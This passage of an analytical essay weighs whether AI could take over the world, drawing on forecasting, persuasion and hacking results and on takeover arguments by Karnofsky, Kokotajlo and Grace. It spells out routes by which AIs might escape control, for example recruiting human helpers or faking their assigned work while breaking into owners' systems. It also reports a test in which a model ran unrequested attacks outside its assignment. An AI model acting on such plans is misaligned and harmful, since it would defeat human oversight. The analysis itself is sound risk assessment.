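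Amodei thinks a powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often as they are made now. He assumes an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that most progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. He rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

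He gives several reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, so skill must matter. Many could have been made earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so different teams could work on them at the same time. He expects a "compressed 21st century", in which decades of progress take only years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure for technology in general: a century of progress in a decade.

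These are informed guesses. The CRISPR story, in which the facts were available but nobody had put them together, supports these guesses well. It is weaker evidence about diamondoid assembly, where researchers lacked a usable image of a surface.

Amodei also argues that the limits can loosen over time but never disappear. At first the AI has to wait for slow experiments like everyone else. Later it may invent faster ones, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require a live animal.

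### Yudkowsky and Soares on experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for experiments would slow even a very fast thinker. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's supplement, they argue that thinking can replace much of the testing. An AI might get more out of old data, run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of a slow, reliable one, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It might also build a device that works whichever theory is true.

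People do the same when testing is expensive. Engineers can't launch a space probe that half works and fix it later, so they spend years getting each one right and equip it with instruments that they can use in ways they haven't thought of yet. Programmers do release software that way, because a new version costs almost nothing.

Their examples also include Einstein's general theory of relativity and the Human Genome Project. Astronomers took years to test Einstein's theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't, which gave careful thinkers good reason to believe it before the eclipse. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. Most of the mapping happened in the project's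 last two years.

The genome project supports both sides. The work went quickly once people had removed a bottleneck, but removing it took more than a decade. A faster thinker would have needed less time to design better machines, but somebody would still have had to build them and find out what went wrong.

Part of the disagreement with Amodei is about what kind of AI to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine minds that think 10,000 times faster than ours and also much better. In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei considers AIs that are faster than the best humans but not radically smarter. Amodei says in a footnote that he expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks the gains will shrink because factors other than intelligence will limit progress.

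The 60 years that titotal gives for nanotechnology is a guess, but if it were right, the job would take six years with everything going ten times faster, and about seven months with everything going a hundred times faster. People and rival AIs could do a lot to prepare in six years but might do very little in seven months. Nobody has good evidence for either speed-up in this field.

### One technology at a time

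Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, thinks this uncertainty is partly a result of neglect. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) begins with a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Such a forecast needs a claim about how good the AIs would be and another about how hard the technology is. Epoch AI says researchers have worked hard on the first and hardly at all on the second. It proposes three steps:

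1. Choose one technology and define it precisely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AIs there are, how capable and fast they are, and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Researchers could then change an assumption and estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if the AIs matched human experts and worked at human speed, or if they worked a hundred times faster.

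Even if nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch AI suggests that we can put a lower bound on what it could do by modeling AIs that match human experts. Suppose someone could show that a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts at almost every mental task, would develop nanotechnology in three years. If each one were replaced with a smarter AI and everything else stayed the same, the smarter AIs could follow the same plan, so they would need three years at most. They might find a better plan and finish in three months, but we wouldn't have to know that plan to be confident about the three years.

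Even if a billion experts would fail to build a technology, a billion superintelligences might succeed. But the experts' failure would show where they get stuck, and anyone who expected the superintelligences to succeed would have to explain how they could get past that point.

The bound also applies only if everything else stays the same. We can learn little about one AI hiding on stolen computers from a scenario in which a billion AIs have laboratories and willing human helpers. The hidden AI couldn't run anywhere near a billion copies of itself.

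Epoch AI defends the method with two successes. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around most of the world, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and that a list including the failures might look much worse.

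The Nanofactory Collaboration belongs on that longer list, at least for its schedule. Clarke and Tsiolkovsky showed that something could work, which is easier than predicting when it will. The date also matters for a takeover argument, because people and other AIs will be improving their defences in the meantime.

### A power grid that doubles in weeks

Epoch AI knew of only one public example of the kind of analysis it was proposing, the physicist Damon Binder's work on energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder asks how fast an economy could expand its power supply if robots did all the work.

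His starting point is the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if the panels put all their output into making more panels, the supply couldn't grow faster than

maximum growth rate = 1 / payback time

With steady exponential growth at that rate, the supply doubles in about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the payback time. A payback time of ten days therefore allows a doubling about every seven days.

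Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder instead designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that robots would roll out and staple to the ground. The layers that absorb sunlight are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and made of perovskites, which work well in laboratories but which nobody yet makes into panels like these on a large scale. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night.

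For a system that sends its power 1,000 km, he gets these results:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panels, cables and batteries | About 7 days |
| The same, plus the factories that make them | 13 days |
| The same, plus delays in production and construction | 16 days |

Across all his designs, the limit on doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even if each link in the supply chain adds a delay of up to twelve days. About 24 doublings from one megawatt would match the world's present power use. At 16 days each, they would take a little over a year.

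These are the fastest times that energy alone would allow, and other limits could lengthen them. Binder suspects that robots and computer chips might, because their supply chains are so long. He is more cautious about the economy as a whole. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year with existing technology. The person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

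Binder leaves nanotechnology out of his main calculation, but his reasoning implies a limit on it too. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and cables, so they would also take weeks to double. If they used all their power where they collected it, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drexler's calculation that self-copying machines could double every hour. Some microbes do double every couple of hours, so Binder's result doesn't refute that calculation. But an AI that wanted to replace human industry would need something that can build power grids, which microbes don't do.

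The calculation is useful for judging takeover scenarios because it shows which steps are missing. It assumes plenty of robots, so it leaves out how an AI with none would get its first ones. By the time such a system matched the world's present power use, it would cover about 0.3 percent of the planet's land, so nobody could build it in secret.

### When may an argument assume a technology?

Anyone who wants to include a particular future technology in an argument should be able to do four things:

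- Define it, and show that physics allows it. "Nanotechnology" is too vague, because an altered cell and a diamond factory need separate evidence.
- Describe a way to build it with tools that exist now, including the first tool.
- Say how capable the AI is, how many copies are running, and what equipment it can use. It also matters whether people are helping it, don't know what it is doing or are trying to stop it.
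- Estimate how many experiments it would need and how long they would take, and compare this with the time people would have to react.

As with premise 3 itself, claiming that an AI would develop the technology requires much better answers than claiming that it might.

Machines based on living cells easily pass the first test, and existing biotechnology offers a partial answer to the second. Calculations support diamondoid factories, but in 2023 nobody could take even the first step towards building one. It is unclear whether either technology would pass the third and fourth tests, and the answers could change as laboratories become more automated. Access to laboratories might be the easiest part. If people put AIs in charge of medical research, as Amodei hopes, those AIs will have laboratories without having to hide. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will first direct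 human workers, then run robot factories, and finally reach nanotechnology. In that case, AI would have a great deal of physical power before it built its first nanomachine.

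## Where have AI systems already passed the best humans, and by how much?

An AI that needed laboratories, money or workers would have to get them from people, so it would first need to be good at things people already do, such as persuading, planning and breaking into computers. Researchers can measure these skills today, and the results also give some evidence of how much room each skill has to improve.

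In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named skills in which they expect people are already near the limit.

### Two predictions about the human limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that programs are far better than people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real jobs. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and control the rest themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody could avoid because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think humans are already close to that limit in forecasting and persuasion.

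They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". An AI that outperformed only untrained people, or that changed people's opinions without leading them to act against their own interests, would therefore not refute these predictions. They admit that the predictions are still a little vague, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience.

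In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, or even that there is one human level. The best person in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. The apparent limit has also moved. Someone asked to name the best possible forecasters would have said professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. The group compares putting the limit at today's record to timing the fastest sprinter and concluding that nothing can move faster.

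A series of broken records shows that earlier guesses about the limit were too low, but the next improvement may still be smaller than the last. The AI Futures Project concedes that the remaining room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much", and only measurement can establish how much there is.

Even then, an AI might beat the best human by very little, and a wide margin wouldn't necessarily give it the control over events that premise 3 requires.

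### Persuasion: a lead that depends on speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

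The human debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
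| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The researchers estimated that no individual person was as persuasive as the AI was on average.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

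The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held its messages to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across all the groups, those that made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true mattered less. Participants were almost as likely to suspect an honest partner of making things up as a dishonest one.

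This lead is mostly in speed rather than quality. Narayanan and Kapoor said speed is irrelevant in most areas, but it decided the result here. They could reply that the debaters had no tools. The chat software didn't let anyone paste in text, and the humans couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A debater with a file of ready-made paragraphs might close some of the gap.

The last part of the experiment comes closest to the prediction about self-interest. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

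That still doesn't test the prediction as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. A guard who lets an AI out of a secure building risks his job and perhaps a prison sentence, and nobody in these experiments risked anything comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues do refute the more general idea that expert persuaders are close to the best possible, at least when they write to strangers.

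The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting allies would have to keep talking to them, and they would have to keep answering, which the participants in the experiment were paid to do.

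### Forecasting: level with the best

Each season, the website Metaculus runs a forecasting tournament in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of several dozen events. An AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres and how much a barrel of oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who made the winning program, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

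One tournament proves little, because luck plays a large part. Scott Alexander reported in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that humans had taken the top two places in the spring. An AI built by the startup Preseen came third, but midway through the summer contest it had dropped to about 40th. Only two of the people in the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such results to exhibition matches. But the forecaster, who a year earlier thought that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks it is close.

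ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a more direct comparison with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best language model still clearly trailed them, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A perfect Brier score is zero, and answering 50 percent to every question earns 0.25. By July 2026, the gap between several AI systems and the superforecasters was too small to distinguish from chance, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of those systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

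The institute claims only parity for the AIs. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every month. It planned to question them again in the autumn of 2026. *The copier line* points out that each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Some of an AI's accuracy on those questions may therefore come from the human crowd.

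Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, as worded, still holds, because no result so far shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained teams with simple tools. But the margin is shrinking. In February, Metaculus (2026) still had its professional forecasters ahead of AI but projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. Alexander, who says he has never found a decisive argument against the prediction, expects it to be clear by 2028 whether the prediction is right. He will take the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's view more seriously if AI reaches the level of the best humans and stops there.

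### How much better could a forecaster get?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tried to estimate how much better forecasting could get. He used a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then imagined a prediction market that gives a 50 percent chance to something that will happen, and asked what chance the best possible AI would give it. He based his three answers on the size of past improvements.

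| If the best possible AI improved on the best humans by as much as ... | Its score | Chance it would give the event |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets improved on simple statistical formulas | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs improved on human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that much of this is rough arithmetic based on analogies. The figure in the chess row may also be too low. He put the programs' lead at about three pawns, but Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura at blitz after starting without a rook, which players usually count as five pawns. Alexander thinks it about 70 percent likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He was responding to research on sports and box office forecasts by Daniel Reeves, who suspects that even simple formulas already forecast nearly as well as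 anything can.

An edge of this size helps a great deal if it can be used often. A gambler who wins 54 percent of even bets will be ahead after 1,000 of them more than 99 times in 100, but he loses any single bet almost half the time. Trading is like making the thousand bets, while an attempt to seize power is more like making one, because people would try to prevent a second attempt.

The profits AI has made so far are consistent with this. Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders, used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Alexander asked whether he could repeat that growth starting from $1.9 million, Summer said no. His AI had already taken the limited supply of easy profits on Kalshi, and rivals with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest. His winnings would pay for about a dozen projects the size of the Bun translation. That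 would be a useful start for an AI that had no money, but it is nowhere near enough to buy control of anything important.

Good forecasts can also bring influence through the people who rely on them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for a large American company and the British government. These customers decide for themselves what to do with a forecast, but an adviser they trusted completely would have more power over them, even if it were no better than the best human.

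The tournaments test forecasts of what will happen, but a schemer choosing between plans would also need to predict what would happen under each one. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, and the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted for that article expected gradual improvement and thought that AIs were still behind the best superforecasters. To study cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Forecasts over many years are harder to check because the results can take decades to arrive.

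### Hacking and mathematics

In hacking, the most striking evidence comes from incidents and simulations, which have no team of human experts for comparison. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, tampering with software they relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

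That test was entirely simulated, but the July break-in at Hugging Face was real. Together they show that AI agents can carry out complicated attacks without step-by-step help and are quickly getting better at it. This evidence doesn't establish whether the agents are better than the best human hackers, let alone whether they have Bostrom's hacking superpower. It also doesn't measure how long an AI could keep control of a network once its owners noticed and started disconnecting machines.

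Mathematics offers clearer scores. The hardest part of FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, has research-level problems with answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched this part in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem, which no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared that the test no longer distinguished between the best systems. This makes it hard to use the test to measure how far AI leads in mathematics. The test is also limited to problems with known answers.

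On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Mathematicians had hardly begun that work when the manuscripts appeared.

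If most of the results hold up, no living mathematician could match that output. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because it requires no laboratory or cooperation, and a computer can reject a bad proof in minutes. A theorem also gives its discoverer no direct power over anyone. It could help a takeover by leading to something else, such as better software or weapons, but that work would face other bottlenecks again.

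### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, a written test can be very different from the work itself. Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, so researchers worry that the models could help an amateur make something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work, in what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Of the novices who had help from AI, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

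So the help made no detectable difference, but with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show that AI made things worse. The trial tested how well beginners did with the models' help, rather than the models' own ability. A model may be able to give the right instructions, but a beginner may not ask the right question, or may understand the answer and still handle the cells badly. An AI that depended on untrained helpers would face the same difficulty, but one that could hire or deceive experienced biologists would avoid much of it.

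The trial used models from the middle of 2025, and the mathematics results show how much can change in a year. Practical skill may improve more slowly because so much of it is manual. As of October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much better the novices would do with current models.

### Research without an answer key

Bostrom's outline of a takeover depends more on AI research than on any other skill. AI agents already beat experts at some parts of AI research. For example, they have found faster ways to train a small language model, a task in which a program scores each attempt and the agent can try thousands of times.

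Most research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two good unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and internet access. The papers' human authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results as they would submissions to a major conference.

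The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers outright, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. They found that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Records of the agents' work show where they went wrong. They began with ideas much like the human authors' own, but dismissed them after trying them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI programs to review their papers. These programs found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both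 papers broke the conference's length rules.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, have a public stake in the limits of AI and helped to design the test. But the verdicts weren't close, and a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. AI papers have sometimes done better in blind review. In 2025 one scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes.

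These failures matter beyond research because strategizing, another of Bostrom's superpowers, also requires noticing when a plan isn't working, finding another, and spending time and money sensibly. The agents did all of this poorly over six days, even with nobody trying to stop them. Stronger agents were available by the autumn of 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

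## Does the case for catastrophe need unlimited powers?

The AI systems of late 2026 beat the best humans at some tasks and do badly at others, so no known machine has all six of Bostrom's superpowers. Holden Karnofsky thinks the case for worry doesn't need one. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

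### Three hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Adapting figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

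or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would amount to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the American armed forces, reserves included.

The estimate depends on a copy being extremely cheap to run compared with the cost of training. If training cost $10 billion, each copy would cost about $33 a year to run on Karnofsky's figures. The agents that translated Bun in 2026 cost about $230 a day, so $10 billion would keep only about 120,000 of them running for a year. That is the workforce of one large company, and Karnofsky's argument needs one closer in size to a country's. Prices may fall a long way, though, and they may be much higher than the cost of the computing.

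He expects the number of copies to grow. They could earn money by writing software or trading in financial markets, and they or their owners could spend it on more hardware. They could also work out how to run more copies on the same machines. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

At this point people could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's AIs need what he calls a headquarters, where they can run computers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. He suggests several ways to get one. They could use payment, threats or promises to recruit people who would rent property and servers in their own names. They could break into their owner's systems and make it look as if they were doing their assigned work. If people had already put them in charge of military drones, they might use the drones to defend a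 piece of territory. From the headquarters they would develop weapons, build robots and infiltrate other computers until they could overpower everyone else.

Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If people ran only a few powerful AIs, the world would still be full of computers that could run more. A single escaped AI could rent some of them through human helpers, and the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm to outsiders.

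Karnofsky begins by supposing that, "for some weird reason", people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason to other posts, which is fair, because what AIs would want belongs to premise 2. But premise 3 also depends heavily on coordination. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would each have AI by saying that only the total strength of AIs relative to humans matters. That is true if the AIs all take the same side, but if many of them stay loyal to their owners, humanity has millions of AI workers of its own.

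Even disloyal AIs would have to spend most of their time on the jobs people gave them, or someone might notice. If 300 million copies could secretly divert a thousandth of their effort, they would have the equivalent of 300,000 full-time conspirators. That would be a formidable organisation, but smaller than the population of most countries.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones. In a 2020 post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo used three conquests from the early 16th century to argue that an AI might need only a modest advantage to take over.

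Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace. His expedition was illegal, and he then had to hurry back to the coast to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him for it. In 1521 he captured the capital, Tenochtitlán, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants when the war began.

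Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised its emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him when they met. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

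Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all this. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done similar things before. The Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. None of them knew much about the places they were invading, and they spent a surprising amount of time fighting each other.

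Kokotajlo argues that an AI with a comparable lead wouldn't need swarms of tiny robots or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It could advise one group of humans in a conflict with another, and by the time its side had won, the AI might be the real ruler.

Readers objected that the conquests owed much to disease. The objection is strongest for Peru, where smallpox had arrived before Pizarro, killed the emperor and his heir, and helped start a civil war. In Mexico the epidemic began after Cortés landed. Kokotajlo replied that the epidemic also struck Cortés's local allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He suggested that disease mattered mainly because it caused chaos that the invaders could exploit.

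Even if an epidemic had removed nine-tenths of the Inca empire's strength, the remaining tenth would still have vastly outnumbered Pizarro's 168 men. But a state that has lost its rulers and is at war with itself may have lost far more than nine-tenths of its ability to resist. Pizarro's victory is therefore better evidence of what a small force can do to a collapsing state than to a healthy one. An AI might get similar help from a crisis it didn't cause. If it had to create an epidemic itself, it would face the laboratory problems that slow other new technologies.

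Local allies mattered at least as much. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed with them. An AI could also find quarrels to exploit, since countries and companies already compete. But people today can read about what happened to Cortés's allies, who had no earlier conquest of Mexico to learn from. An AI would also depend at first on computers in buildings that its opponents own, whereas the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain.

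We can't infer from three victories how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the winners. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he started writing, and went looking because he expected a third case from the same period. He also says there were few comparable empires for Europeans to fail against. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed. The cases show that a force with a tiny share of the world's resources can win, but they are little evidence that it usually would.

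### Six hurdles or six routes

How much power a takeover story has to assume also depends on how its parts fit together.

Suppose an AI has to clear six hurdles, such as avoiding detection, getting money and finding safe computers, and has a 90 percent chance at each. If the chances are independent, meaning that success at one hurdle tells you nothing about the others, it clears all six with probability

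0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Suppose instead that there are six routes to power, each with only a 20 percent chance of working, and that one is enough. All six fail with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so at least one works 74 percent of the time. To do as well on the six hurdles, the AI would need a 95 percent chance at each one. MIRI's remark that only one takeover approach has to work relies on this arithmetic, which allows the AI to be quite bad at each approach.

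Both calculations assume independence, which is hard to believe in either case. A very capable AI would do better at every hurdle and on every route, while good security would hinder it everywhere. Suppose defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, the AI has a 99 percent chance at each hurdle or a 38 percent chance on each route. If they are strong, those chances fall to 81 percent and 2 percent. The averages are still 90 and 20 percent, but the results change:

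| | All chances independent | Defences are weak or strong everywhere | One common cause settles everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing six hurdles, 90% each on average | 53% | 61% | 90% |
| At least one of six routes working, 20% each on average | 74% | 53% | 20% |

When hurdles share a common cause, clearing one is a sign that the AI can clear the rest, so a critic who multiplies the separate probabilities of clearing six hurdles may make takeover look too unlikely. A common cause also lowers the chance that at least one of several alternative routes works, because whatever blocks one probably blocks the others. A defender who counts six routes may therefore make takeover look too likely. A safer estimate uses the probability that the AI clears each hurdle given that it has cleared the ones before, or that each route works given that the others have failed.

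Real scenarios mix the two structures. If there are six independent routes with six hurdles each, the AI almost always wins with a 90 percent chance at every hurdle, but wins only about 9 percent of the time with a 50 percent chance. The routes may also share hurdles. Karnofsky describes many ways to get a headquarters, but nearly everything afterwards depends on having one, so people who could reliably keep AIs off unmonitored computers would block most of his routes at once. Trying several routes together also gives people more chances to notice, and one failed attempt could put them on guard against the rest.

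### People have groups and tools too

Karnofsky and Kokotajlo both compare AIs with people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks such comparisons often start from the wrong idea of what makes people powerful.

She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Like Henrich, she attributes the difference to the society around Bob. Without such a society, a machine as clever as one human would be no better off than Alice.

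Grace also warns against comparing one machine with the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons on its own. She thinks such an AI would by default work within the economy like everyone else, and its owners would receive the money it earned.

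She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating with each other, so her objection does less damage to Karnofsky, whose AIs already form a society. If his numbers are right and the copies cooperate, they would have about 3,000 times as many workers as the Manhattan Project. Her objection is much stronger against a scenario in which one clever program hides on a few stolen servers.

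People's tools will improve too. Grace notes that an AI that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022. The fair comparison is between an AI acting on its own and people using the best AI available. She expects the independent AI to keep an advantage in fast-moving situations, where consulting a tool wastes time. For a large, slow job such as advanced science, the advantage might be small.

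Grace also questions how much intelligence is worth against other advantages, such as money, allies and a good reputation. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Whoever has more control today will plausibly tend to gain more. But an AI that starts with little could take over only if the more intelligent side gains control even when its opponent has far more money, weapons and territory. Grace knows of no reason to think this is generally true. She still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

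### Intelligence is not power

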